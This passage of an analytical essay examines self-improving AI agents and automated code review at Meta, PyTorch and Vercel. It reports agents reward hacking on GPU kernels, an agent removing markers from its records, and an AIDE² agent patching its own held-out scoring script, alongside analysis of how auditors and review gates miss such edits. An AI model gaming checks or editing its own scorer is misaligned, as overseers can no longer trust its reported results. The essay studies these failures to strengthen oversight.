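That is 28 percent for five edits, 48 percent for ten and 73 percent for twenty. A system that typically made twenty harmless edits per iteration would therefore score about as high as HyperAgents, even with no real problems.

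This calculation probably overstates how often the auditor would flag harmless edits. The planted good edits were placed where a bad one might go and closely resembled it, whereas most real edits are easier to clear. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, twenty harmless edits would produce a false finding in only 18 percent of iterations, but nobody knows the rate for ordinary edits. The error rates matter most for ADAS, the system with the highest rate, but they are least certain there because none of the planted test set came from it.

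Differences between the systems are also hard to interpret. A loop that rewrites more code in each iteration creates more opportunities for both real faults and false alarms. Wang and colleagues describe a distinct profile for each system. For example, HyperAgents' findings are concentrated in evaluation (59 percent), while the Darwin Gödel Machine has a larger share in recording (30 percent). But on the planted edits, Luna named the right role only 40 percent of the time, counting missed edits as errors, and a little over half the time among the edits it found.

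Some real runs do contain such edits. Wang and colleagues identified examples by hand before they built the test set. They also inspected a sample of Luna's findings on real runs, but the rates in the table are the model's output. A better estimate would require people to label a random sample of iterations from each system, including those that Luna passed as clean.

### AIDE²: selecting on a private grade

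*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, also from September 2026, presents a loop called AIDE² that tries to prevent the problem through its choice of score. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and agent design. It receives a public score for each attempt, then submits one solution per task. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code.

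The outer loop doesn't use the public scores to choose between versions. It grades each version a by how its solutions do on held-out data:

g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T,

where r_t is the private score of the solution to task t and T is the number of tasks. A rewrite replaces the current version only if its grade is higher. Every version gets the same budget in dollars for a given task, so a rewrite cannot win by spending more. Unlike in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that writes the edits stayed the same throughout the main run. A fault in an accepted version would persist in the code, but it would not impair the editor.

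In eight days the outer loop made 99 proposals and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that engineers had developed over two years. The private grade often affected the decision. In this run and two others, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that ran well enough to be graded had beaten the current version on the public signal.

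The research agent can't see its grade, but the outer-loop agent that rewrites it reads the grades of earlier versions before proposing the next. The loop can therefore gradually fit the selection tasks, as a team can fit a hidden test set by repeatedly resubmitting to it. Noise also inflates the best grade. Differences of 0.004 to 0.007 were small compared with the variation between runs. If the noise in a grade had a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 100 equally good versions would score about 0.025 above average by chance, a third of the reported gain.

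As with autoresearch, luck alone would produce about four accepted changes if none of the 99 rewrites had any effect, so the seven acceptances are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem. The other two complete runs accepted two and four. The comparison with luck is rough because many rewrites made the agent much worse, which left fewer chances to set a record score by luck. The tests outside the loop are better evidence of improvement. The table gives the average result on each, with its standard error.

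| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest performance) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (percentile) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (improvement, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecast-skill gain) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beats the starting agent on the first three benchmarks by more than noise would explain. Its lead over the human-built agent is clear only on ALE-Bench. WeatherBench 2 has only one task, with three runs per agent, but the final agent did well in all three.

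### Reward hacking on 38 kernel cases

The researchers also tested whether the rewritten agents did less reward hacking. They used GPU kernels, which had played no part in selection. Each of the 38 cases paired a kernel with a neural network whose training could use it. A case counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2 percent faster in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup there. The researchers averaged speedups over three runs.

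The rate was 55 percent (21 of 38 cases) for the starting agent, 32 percent (12 of 38) for the final agent, and 39 percent (15 of 38) for the human-built agent.

The fall from 21 to 12 is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If the two sets of results were independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from about 2 to 45 percentage points. But the agents worked on the same cases, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many cases changed in each direction. If nine improved and none got worse, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.4 percent of the time. If fifteen improved and six got worse, it would occur about 8 percent of the time. Several cases may also involve the same kernel, which would make the effective sample smaller than 38.

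The comparison with the human-built agent depends on three cases, too few to suggest that either agent is better. All these figures describe one final agent from one run, so they don't show that selecting on a private grade generally reduces reward hacking.

The hacking rate is a share of all 38 cases, so it would also fall if an agent found fewer isolated speedups. Each run had only 20 steps, and the gap between visible and real gains tends to grow over longer runs. The researchers cannot say which rewrite caused the fall. One candidate is a warning the loop had added to every code-writing prompt that hidden data would decide the score, along with an instruction to prefer robust solutions. Similar warnings had inconsistent effects in the GPU experiments with GPT-5-mini.

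All five researchers work at Weco AI, which develops both AIDE² and the human-built agent. AI Engineer lists two of them, Zhengyao Jiang and Yuxiang Wu, as the company's CEO and CTO. The company has an interest in showing that its agents can improve themselves, so outside replication would be valuable, especially of the kernel result.

A lower rate on kernels also doesn't mean the self-edits were sound. Wang and colleagues didn't audit AIDE², but its developers report an edit that an auditor would have wanted to review. The held-out scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if a single case failed. The final agent contained a patch that prevented this, and the agent described the patch as "a narrow, low-risk intervention". The developers point out that the patch repaired the scorer instead of exploiting it.

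The repair may well have been right, but it meant that a patched version could earn credit on that task where an earlier version got nothing for the same work. Part of the patched version's higher grade could therefore have come from the repair. A person who saw the edit in time could have fixed the script for every version and regraded the current one. The patch also suggests that, for this task at least, the agent's code could affect the private grade.

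### Which self-edits a person would need to see

A reviewer could have read every self-edit in these projects, because agents take so long to test that new ones appeared slowly. AIDE² produced a proposal about every two hours, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench produced about six new agents a day for two weeks. But in AIDE², most of the reviewer's time would have gone to the 92 of 99 proposals that never became the basis for another version, although the outer-loop agent could still borrow ideas from them.

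Reviewing only the accepted edits would have meant seven reviews in eight days. Faults in accepted edits persist, so each review protects the work that follows. If a reviewer had found a serious fault in the step 6 rewrite only at the end, the 93 later proposals would have been built on faulty code or compared with a misleading grade. The loop can also keep running during a review. If the reviewer takes 12 hours to respond, the loop makes about six more proposals in that time, and only those are wasted if the reviewer rejects the edit.

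The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps almost every agent that works, so it has no equally short list to review. The natural choice is to wait until final acceptance and read the edits that led to the agent someone wants to use. For the agent that had removed the markers, a reviewer would have read two edits. The disadvantage is that a fault found in an early ancestor may disqualify much of the archive.

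A third option is to read only the edits that affect scoring and records. This would have covered both the marker edit and the patch to AIDE²'s scoring, but it is hard to write as a simple rule. The markers were in the agent's main program, so a reviewer who received only changes to the checking functions would not have seen the marker edit. File permissions on those functions wouldn't have stopped it either. The rule has to include any code that produces something the scorer reads, and someone has to identify that code before the run.

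An automatic auditor could help find such edits, and it would be cheap enough to run on every edit. Luna's full test on about 1,800 planted cases cost $7.90, less than half a cent per case. GPT-5.6 Sol found more of the bad edits (86.7 percent) at about 14 cents per case, but raised more false alarms. Neither is accurate enough to decide which edits a person can skip. If a line of descent contains four bad edits and detections are independent, Luna finds all four only 31 percent of the time and Sol 57 percent. Luna also reported a problem in almost three quarters of HyperAgents' iterations, so a reviewer who followed up every alarm would save little time.

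A loop like AIDE² accepts few enough edits for a person to read them all. It makes sense to also review any rejected edit that touches the scorer's inputs, because it may reveal a weakness that a later version could exploit. However, reading an edit doesn't always show whether it has an effect. The final AIDE² agent is complicated, and its developers don't know which parts produce the gains. One accepted edit added a rule intended to avoid picking solutions with lucky scores, but when the developers replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it had not changed any choices.

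*Self-improving agents still need humans* (2026) describes a process in which a person decides what the coding agent goose should fix before goose writes the edit. Its developers run a public benchmark and have goose compare its failures with another harness's successes on the same tasks. A person then reads several of these comparisons, decides what general weakness they share, and asks goose to fix it. According to the post, without this step an agent might write a separate set of instructions for each benchmark task.

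This guards against overfitting, but a sensible plan can still lead to a faulty edit, so someone should also read the result. The post gives no figures for the improvement, but it describes two problems found through the comparisons. In the first, goose kept exploring after it had enough information to finish, because it couldn't track how many turns it had used. In the second, it could no longer open image files from disk. The human developers had accidentally deleted that tool in an earlier change and noticed only when they compared a failed run with a successful one.

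## Meta's automatic merging and the raising of its risk threshold

In the self-editing experiments, no automatic auditor was accurate enough to decide which edits didn't need human review. Meta already lets software make that decision for the code behind its products. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), estimates how risky a change is, has a language model read it, and can merge it without human review if both results are good enough. By May 2026, when Meta published a paper on it, RADAR had merged more than 330,000 changes, and Meta had loosened its risk threshold.

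### Why Meta stopped reviewing every change

In November 2022, Meta still had a rule that every change "must be reviewed, without exception" (Meta, 2022). The company was trying to speed up reviews without letting them become a formality. According to *Meta's surprising key to faster code reviews*, it therefore also tracked "eyeball time", the time reviewers spend looking at a change.

Coding agents then increased the amount of code to review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that, in one year, significant lines per human-merged change rose by 105.9 percent and changes per developer rose by 51 percent. Meta attributes over 80 percent of the increase to agents. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now submits about 3.1 times as many lines as a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had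 thousands of changes waiting for review.

One source of these changes is RACER, Meta's code-editing agent. It works from runbooks, which are stored prompts with the instructions and limits for one kind of change, such as removing unused code. RACER can also run as an improvement loop, in which it finds problems on code-quality dashboards, creates a task for each, writes the change and assigns a reviewer. The proxy metrics are the dashboards' measures, such as cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a piece of code. When Meta did the study, RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59 percent of them without human revisions.

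### Four routes through RADAR

RADAR sorts changes by source before it looks at their content. Each source has its own conditions.

| Source of the change | Model reads each change | Risk score | Clean record needed | Daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformation | No | No | No | No |
| Transformation by a language model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| RACER runbook | Yes | Yes | 60 days | Yes |
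| Human author | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A fixed transformation applies the same rule everywhere, such as renaming a function in every file that uses it. People approve the rule once, and RADAR then accepts every change the rule produces. A language model may write something different each time, so RADAR checks each of the model's changes individually.

Human authors must have a suitable role, such as software engineer or data scientist, or more than ten commits in the past year. They must also belong to an on-call rotation, a group that takes turns responding to failures. If a change passes RADAR's checks, its author can merge it immediately and have someone review it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether to waive that review. The author can always wait for a human reviewer before merging.

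RADAR excludes open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting), and anything for which Meta requires an additional review, however safe the change looks. A bot's changes are eligible only if Meta has approved the bot as a source. For human authors, RADAR also rejects unfinished work, changes that a reviewer has already refused, and changes that contain certain phrases or touch certain files.

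### One agent-written change, from task to merge

Suppose a RACER runbook removes dead code (code that nothing uses any more). RACER finds no calls to a function that formats dates for an old monthly report. The agent deletes the function in a sandbox, runs its verification steps and submits the change.

RADAR first checks that the runbook has a clean record, is under its daily cap, and is not on Meta's list of permanently blocked runbooks. It then applies the fixed exclusions and compares the change's risk score with the runbook's threshold.

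Next, a language model reads the change and classifies each part as safe or risky. Safe categories include removing dead code, reformatting and adding tests. Risk signals include bugs, security holes, large structural changes and code that takes a lot of effort to review. The model can accept the change only if it finds no risk signal and gives a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Meta doesn't report how often the model is right when it gives an 8, so the number is hard to interpret.

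The approved change then waits for a set time and merges unless a human reviewer rejects it. Each use of RADAR can have a different delay, and Meta doesn't give typical lengths. The delay isn't a checkpoint, because the loop proceeds without a decision from anyone. Reviewers can give few of the changes much attention. On its busiest days, RADAR reviews about 25,000 changes. If it approves 60 percent of them, spending one minute on each approved change would take 250 hours.

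In this example, another program might build the function's name while it runs, so a search of the code wouldn't find the call. The tests and the model could easily miss the call too. The deletion would then merge, and the report would fail at the end of the month. Someone who remembered how the report worked could have objected during the delay, but only if they saw the change.

### The risk score and its percentiles

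The Diff Risk Score is a machine-learning model that predicts how likely a code change is to cause harm, mainly a failure in the live service (a production incident). Meta first built it to let low-risk changes through during code freezes, when teams otherwise stop merging. About 20 features at Meta now use it.

Meta gives the example of a score that flags the riskiest 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would cause incidents at six times the average rate. The score would miss the other 40 percent of incident-causing changes, so the unflagged 90 percent of changes would cause incidents at 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, times the average rate.

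Meta writes its thresholds as percentiles. If 1,000 changes are sorted from safest to riskiest, P5 admits the first 50, P20 the first 200 and P50 the first 500. The default for human authors is P5. In one large organisation within Meta, which the paper calls OrgA, and in its partner organisations, the standard for bots is P20, and approved RACER runbooks with good safety records get P50.

The amount of risk that a percentile threshold allows can change. If agents start to write riskier code and Meta recalculates the percentiles, the safest half of changes will be riskier than before, although the setting is still P50. If Meta keeps the old cut-off scores instead, fewer than half of the changes will qualify.

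Each organisation chooses its own thresholds and decides which automated sources to allow. A central team maintains the defaults elsewhere in the company. OrgA has gone furthest. According to one passage in Meta's paper, its setting for bots effectively bypasses the risk score and relies on the model reviewer, but another passage gives OrgA's thresholds as P20 and P50. The passages may describe different dates or different bots, but if the first is right, some changes merge with one fewer safeguard than the general description suggests.

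The score may also underestimate the risk of merging changes without human review. Until recently, people reviewed every change at Meta, so its older data only include incidents that happened despite review. Suppose a certain kind of change often contains a small mistake that reviewers always correct. These changes cause no incidents, so a model trained on those data would score them as low-risk. If RADAR then merges them without a reviewer, the mistakes reach users. Meta doesn't describe the training data in enough detail to estimate the size of this effect.

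### How a runbook earns a looser threshold

RADAR merges a runbook's changes only after the runbook has had 60 days with no incidents, few reverts, few rejections by human reviewers, and a minimum number of merged changes. A runbook with a strong safety record can then get the P50 threshold and a higher daily cap. Caps range from 10 to 2,000 changes. At the highest cap, one runbook could produce more changes in two days than all of RACER was merging in a week.

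Sixty days without an incident is weak evidence when incidents are rare. Suppose the runbook has merged 300 changes, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an incident. The chance of a clean record is

0.999^300 ≈ 0.74.

Even a runbook ten times as risky would have no incidents about 5 percent of the time. It takes about 3,000 changes without an incident to show with 95 percent confidence that the incident rate is below one in 1,000. Reverts and rejections are presumably more common than incidents, so they reveal more about a runbook with a few hundred changes. Meta doesn't publish its minimum number of changes or its limits for reverts and rejections.

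A good record under P20 is also weak evidence about P50. Under the old setting, only the safest changes merged automatically, and people reviewed the rest. Under the new setting, changes between the 20th and 50th percentiles also merge automatically, and nobody has seen how they perform without review. The best guide is how often reviewers rejected changes in that range. If reviewers had been accepting nearly all of them without asking for revisions, there would be a reasonable case for merging them without review.

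The safety record is also useful after Meta raises the threshold. RADAR can block a runbook that has had several reverts while allowing another that makes similar changes to continue, and Meta can pause a use of RADAR that causes incidents. These controls limit repeated harm, but only after someone has noticed the first failures.

### The exclusion for test runbooks

Meta also blocks runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", to avoid automated changes to its test infrastructure without human oversight. This is sensible because a faulty test affects every later change that relies on it.

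But the rule excludes runbooks by name, while the model reviewer checks the content. A runbook called "simplify conditions" could change a function and its test together. Its name wouldn't trigger the exclusion, and the reviewer treats test updates as a safe pattern. The reviewer might detect a weaker test, but it would have to distinguish a harmless update from one that hides a fault.

A rule based on files would cover more of these cases. RADAR already blocks certain files for human authors, and Meta could similarly send any runbook change that edits a test to a person. This would slow many useful changes, since good patches often include tests. A narrower rule could let through new tests and stop only changes that delete or rewrite existing ones.

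### From P25 to P50

During the rollout, Meta raised a risk threshold from P25 to P50. In a sample of 1,000 changes ranked from lowest to highest risk, the higher threshold also admits the 250 changes ranked 251 to 500. The paper doesn't say which sources had been at P25. The approved runbooks are the most likely candidates, since they are now at P50.

Over the whole period, RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. After the threshold went up, its approval rate was 60.31 percent. Meta reports that reverts occurred at one third of the rate for other changes, and production incidents at one fiftieth. It concludes that the higher threshold increased automation "without degrading safety".

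The paper gives no approval rate from before Meta raised the threshold, so the size of any increase is unknown. The published totals don't suggest a large one. RADAR merged 62.0 percent of all the changes it reviewed, slightly more than the 60.31 percent it approved after the threshold was raised. The two percentages may not be comparable, because the approval rate covers only eligible changes. The approval rate is also labeled "L7", which probably means the last seven days, and a single week may not be typical.

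The approval rate can exceed 50 percent under P50 if Meta calculates the percentiles over all its changes. The changes that reach RADAR are probably safer than average, so more than half of them can fall in the safest half overall. Some changes also skip the risk score.

The safety figures don't separate the period under P25 from the period under P50, so they could hide a large rise in the incident rate after Meta raised the threshold. Suppose that changes outside RADAR cause one incident per 1,000. One fiftieth of that is 0.02 per 1,000, or about 11 incidents across RADAR's 535,290 changes. If Meta raised the threshold after four fifths of these changes, the incident rate could then have risen sixfold and still produced the same total.

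| Period | Changes | Incidents per 1,000 | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under P25 | 428,000 | 0.01 | 4.3 |
| Under P50 | 107,000 | 0.06 | 6.4 |
| Combined | 535,000 | 0.02 | 10.7 |

The combined rate is still one fiftieth of the rate for other changes. If half of the later changes were newly eligible, and the rest kept their old incident rate, the newly eligible ones would cause incidents at 11 times that old rate. Even then, RADAR's later rate would be about one seventeenth of the rate for other changes, which Meta might find acceptable. But it would be wrong to conclude that raising the threshold had no effect on safety.

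### Why low-risk changes have few incidents

Meta tested the difference in incident rate between RADAR's changes and the rest. If the two groups had the same rate, a gap as large as the reported one would occur by chance less than once in a million times. Selection could still explain the gap. *RADAR at Meta* (2026), a blog post on the system, points out that RADAR approves only changes it has classified as low-risk.

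Selection alone could produce a very large gap in incident rates. Suppose RADAR merged exactly the safer half of all changes, and 98 percent of the incident-causing changes were in the other half. Its incident rate would be 1/49 of the rate for other changes, even if its review prevented no incidents. Real selection is less exact, but RADAR also excludes complicated changes and sensitive code, which widens the gap.

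Meta may also understate RADAR's rates by calculating them over all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 203,570 that it didn't merge. People presumably reviewed and merged some of those, while others never merged and so could not cause an incident. If none of them merged, RADAR's rates per merged change would be 1.6 times as high. Its revert rate would then be a little over half that of the comparison group, and its incident rate one thirty-first. The correction is probably smaller, and Meta may have counted unmerged changes in the comparison group too.

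The totals are also weak evidence about RACER, because Meta doesn't break down the results by source. On its busiest days, RADAR reviewed as many changes in about three hours as RACER merged in a week, so most of the changes it reviewed came from other sources. A low incident rate among human-written changes or simple transformations wouldn't show that agent-written changes were equally safe.

A footnote contains more direct evidence. Experts at Meta examined every incident and seem to have judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them (the wording is unclear). If so, removing human review did not cause those incidents. But the experts already knew that each change had failed, and Meta doesn't explain how they decided what a reviewer would have noticed. Including faulty changes that reviewers had caught before merging would have shown whether the experts could recognise a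 catchable fault.

The paper acknowledges several of these limits. It calls the comparison observational and notes that new sources, an updated model or different validation rules could have arrived at the same time as the new threshold. Its conclusion about safety is firmer than those caveats allow. All the researchers work at Meta, which does not release the underlying data.

Meta reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100 percent reduction would bring the time to zero. Perhaps human-reviewed changes took 330 percent longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction 77 percent. If they took 3.3 times as long, the reduction would be 70 percent. The other speed figure, a 35 percent fall in median review time, is arithmetically possible. Selection affects both figures, since a small cleanup is likely to close faster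 than a new feature regardless of who reviews it.

### Data that would test the new threshold

A useful before-and-after comparison would start with the changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles, because the new setting affects only those. Meta would need to count the merged changes, reverts and incidents in that range for each period, separately for each source. It would also need to follow every change for the same length of time, such as 60 days. Otherwise the newest changes would look safer only because they had had less time to fail.

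Organisations that kept the old threshold would provide a control. If their incident rate rose by the same amount over the same months, the new threshold would be an unlikely cause.

A randomised trial would give a clearer answer. Meta could let half of the changes in the new range merge automatically and send the other half to human reviewers, as it did before. This would carry no more risk than raising the threshold for all of them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two small rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs roughly

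n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

changes. If automatic merging doubled the revert rate from 1 to 2 percent, about 2,350 changes in each group would be enough. A doubling of the incident rate from one to two in 10,000 would take about 235,000 in each. RADAR's volume makes the first trial easy and the second one slow, so the company would probably have to decide on the basis of reverts and watch for incidents over a longer period.

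Meta may already have data for a rough version of this trial. A change at the 49th percentile can merge automatically, while one at the 51st goes to a person, although their predicted risks are almost the same. Comparing outcomes just above and below the threshold would show how much human review adds at that level of risk. This comparison would also work better for reverts than for incidents, because so few changes fall close to the threshold.

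None of this helps unless someone has decided what result would be bad enough to restore the old threshold. Meta would need to set that limit before looking at the data, so that the results couldn't influence it.

### Reverts and incidents as proxy metrics

Meta wants code that works and that its engineers can maintain. Reverts and incidents are proxies for part of this, and the paper describes its safety outcomes as proxies. If engineers fix a fault with another change instead of reverting the original, and the fault never becomes an incident, neither measure counts it. Engineers also revert some harmless changes as a precaution. When several changes merge close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused an incident.

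A revert also requires somebody to notice the problem. With ordinary review, at least two people have seen a change and may connect it with a later failure. If RADAR merges an agent's change overnight, perhaps nobody has read it. The deleted date function might go unnoticed for weeks, and the engineer who finds the broken report might simply write a new function. The revert rate could therefore be low partly because few people read the changes. Meta could estimate how many problems go unnoticed by having engineers inspect a random sample of automatically merged changes.

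The risk score and the safety measure can also both miss harm that doesn't cause an incident. Meta built the score mainly to predict incidents, then used incidents to judge whether the score's threshold was safe. Suppose a type of change makes an app slightly slower each time, but never enough to count as an incident. The score can rate such changes as safe, and the incident rate will appear to confirm it. An independent check would measure something else, such as the app's speed over several months.

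The two measures could become even less reliable now that automatic merging depends on them. A runbook needs a low revert rate to merge automatically, so its owners have a reason to avoid reverts. They might write safer prompts, as intended, but they could also patch a faulty change instead of reverting it, or argue that a failure doesn't qualify as an incident. Meta doesn't report that anyone has done this, but the rule gives owners an incentive to do both. Counting follow-up fixes along with reverts would remove some of that incentive.

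Neither measure shows whether engineers still understand the code. Review helps people learn about each other's work, and a team may not miss that knowledge until it has to repair something unfamiliar. The paper says that this loss of knowledge is currently acceptable because RADAR handles a different kind of change from the typical human-reviewed one. It attributes this conclusion to a network analysis that it doesn't present. It also warns that this may not hold as RADAR covers more changes.

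### GreenLight in PyTorch

RADAR excludes open-source code, so it does not cover PyTorch, which originated at Meta. *PyTorch's playbook for AI coding, as of May 2026* (Yang, 2026) announced a plan to build an open-source version of RADAR. That version, GreenLight, now approves pull requests from PyTorch's own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

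The plan limited automatic approval to maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the affected files. An outside contributor would still need a human reviewer, even for a tiny correction. Yang explains that the system depends on trusting the author. The requirements for becoming a maintainer give some idea of the basis for that trust. To maintain the part of PyTorch that builds and tests the code, a contributor needs at least six merged commits, one of them from the last six months, and the support of the current maintainers (PyTorch, 2026).

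Yang writes that the tool should only remove friction from pull requests that are already easy to review, and that the intention is "not to relax" PyTorch's standard for merging. He also reports that RADAR's approvals inside Meta have been good, though he gives no figures. Under the playbook, PyTorch's main repository still does not accept unreviewed AI-generated code. Experiments with such code must stay in separate repositories, where mistakes do less damage, and each must have an accountable human owner.

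Whether this keeps the standard the same depends on whether the standard includes independent review. PyTorch's *Typical Pull Request Workflow* (2023) describes how a reviewer approves the change, the tests pass, and someone then gives the command to merge. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so a maintainer's change used to need a second person. With GreenLight, the author may be the only person who has read it. The tests and the level of trust in the author can stay the same, but the change loses an independent reader. This hardly matters for a corrected comment, but when a change only looks simple, its author is the person least likely to notice what they overlooked.

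The rule against unreviewed AI code now also depends more on the author. Under the playbook, people should read every line an agent writes for them and take responsibility for it. If a maintainer skips that step and GreenLight approves the pull request, the code can reach the main repository without anyone having read it. Asking a second maintainer to read a random sample of approved pull requests would show how often approved code contains faults, in a small fraction of the time needed to review them all.

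PyTorch's maintainers have also had trouble with a model that was too strict. PyTorch's *AI Agents* lists an October post in which Yang describes Claude as "overly aggressive" in reviewing code. He wrote rules for when a problem should block a merge, including that a fault already in the code should usually get a separate fix. The post's summary doesn't mention GreenLight, but an automatic approver needs similar rules. If it blocks a pull request over every old fault nearby, maintainers will go back to asking each other for approval. Relaxing those rules has much the same effect as raising a risk threshold.

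## What human approval catches: Vercel's trial and studies of reviewers

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, published in April 2026, describes a trial in which the company stopped requiring human approval for low-risk changes to its largest code repository. Before the trial began, Vercel wrote down which results would end it. Vercel sells hosting and developer tools, including the agent that approved the changes and the gateway that carried the calls to the language model, so it had a commercial interest in a good result.

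The repository contains Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards, and receives more than 400 pull requests a week. Every one used to need a person's approval, and the average wait from "ready for review" to merging was 29 hours.

### Labels, phases and stopping limits

A language model reads each pull request's title, description and diff (the lines it changes) and labels it high or low risk. High-risk changes affect authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure. Low-risk changes include styling, documentation, restructured code, tests, and features that are still switched off. Regardless of the model's label, a change to 100 or more files counts as high risk, and changes to certain protected files always need human review.

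Vercel tuned the model to err towards rating changes "high" risk. It gives that rating to 93 percent of changes that affect data integrity and 92 percent of security changes, so the remaining 7 and 8 percent could still skip review unless a fixed rule stops them. Because tests count as low risk, a change that weakens a test can merge without a person seeing it.

For about three weeks, Vercel compared the labels with its own judgements and revised the prompt, while the labels had no effect on merging. The agent then posted each label with its reasons, and engineers could flag mistakes. In the last phase, the agent approved low-risk changes itself. Authors could still ask a colleague for a review, and high-risk changes still needed one.

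Vercel would have stopped if reverts had exceeded 5.1 percent of changes, three times the usual 1.7 percent, or if rollbacks (returning the live site to an earlier version) had exceeded 7.2 a week. It would also have stopped if the team's sentiment had turned negative, though it gives no measure of sentiment.

The revert limit was loose. Vercel could have reverted 34 of the 671 changes that skipped review without exceeding 5.1 percent, and more if the limit covered the whole repository. Low-risk changes that people did review had a revert rate of 0.39 percent, so the unreviewed ones could have been reverted at 13 times that rate and stayed within the limit. Vercel also mentions a 1 percent safety threshold, which seven reverts would have crossed, but doesn't include it among the three limits it lists.

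### No reverts in 671 changes

Vercel reverted none of the 671 unreviewed changes and two of the 513 reviewed low-risk ones. Rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, and Vercel traced none of them to an unreviewed change. The median unreviewed change merged in half an hour, compared with 2.3 hours for a reviewed one.

The 58 percent in the post's title doesn't come from these counts. Only 57 percent of low-risk changes skipped review, and every high-risk change needed human review, so fewer than 57 percent of all changes skipped it. The title probably describes a later period or a different count.

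A true revert rate above zero can easily produce no reverts in 671 changes. Vercel puts the upper limit at 0.6 percent, using the Wilson interval. If the true rate is p, the share of reverts among n changes varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95 percent interval contains every p that lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed share. When the observed share is zero, the highest such p satisfies

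p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p = 3.84(1 − p)/n, and therefore

p = 3.84 / (n + 3.84).

For n = 671 this is 0.57 percent. The same method gives a range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent for the reviewed changes, so the two ranges overlap.

The counts are also consistent with a substantial benefit from review. Suppose the two groups were alike except that skipping review multiplied the revert rate by R. Each revert would then have a probability of 513/(513 + 671R) of falling in the reviewed group, and the probability that both did would be the square of that. This is 19 percent if review makes no difference (R = 1) and 2.6 percent if skipping review quadruples the rate (R = 4). By the usual standard (a 2.5 percent cutoff in each tail), the trial can't rule out a fourfold increase.

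### Why the two groups differ

The groups weren't alike, because nobody assigned changes to them at random. The 513 reviewed changes are 43 percent of the low-risk total, the same share that Vercel says received voluntary reviews. The comparison group therefore seems to consist of changes that somebody chose to have reviewed, and people are more likely to want a review when they are unsure of their code.

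That kind of choice can hide a large benefit from review. Suppose the 671 changes that skipped review had a revert rate of 0.1 percent. Suppose also that the 513 reviewed changes would have had a rate of 1.2 percent without review, but reviewers caught two thirds of the faults. We would then expect about 0.7 reverts in the first group and two in the second, much as Vercel observed, even though review had prevented about four.

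Seventy percent of the voluntary reviews contained no comments. For roughly 360 of the 513 changes, the trial therefore compared no review with approval without comment, so it provides little evidence of what a careful reading would find.

A larger randomised trial could do better, but it would need many changes because reverts of low-risk changes are rare. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the revert rate from 0.4 to 0.2 percent, the trial would need almost 12,000 changes in each group. At 400 pull requests a week, filling both groups would take over a year even if every pull request were low risk.

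Reviewers' objections are more frequent, so they would be easier to study. Vercel reports that reviewers formally requested changes on 0.9 percent of low-risk pull requests. At that rate, they would have requested changes on about six of the 671 unreviewed ones. The true number may be lower because authors probably skipped review for their safest work. It could also be higher because reviewers often ask for a fix in an ordinary comment. Reading the reviewers' actual objections would show whether they concerned real faults or matters of taste.

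### The incident that a person approved

One rollback in the trial followed an incident caused by a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled the change high risk, and a person had approved it. Vercel concludes that the classifier caught the danger and the human let it through. But the label only marked the change as potentially damaging, so the reviewer still had to find the fault. Vercel also doesn't count the dangerous changes that reviewers stopped, and we can't infer that number from one miss.

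The trial offers some evidence that human reviewers are useful on high-risk changes. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3 to 27.2 percent. The extra time may have helped, but the agent's warning comments could also have prompted reviewers to mention security. Hasty approvals of high-risk changes fell only from 12.4 to 11.9 percent, so a lighter load didn't by itself make everyone read more carefully.

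Before the trial, over half of approvals had no comment, and reviewers approved 18 percent of pull requests in under five minutes. A silent approval gives the team no evidence that anyone read the code, but Vercel goes too far in calling this mandatory review "theater". A reviewer who reads a correct change carefully may have nothing to write, and five minutes is enough to review a small change, such as a new button colour. Authors may also take more care when they know a colleague will look.

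### Reviewers at a company that doubled its output

Silent approvals become more worrying as the number of changes grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal after ten months. By then, total pull request volume was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

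The table combines the reported shares with that growth in volume. The row for silent approvals is all human reviews minus those with comments.

| Human review received | Share before (%) | Share at the end (%) | Pull requests at the end, per 100 before |
|---|---|---|---|
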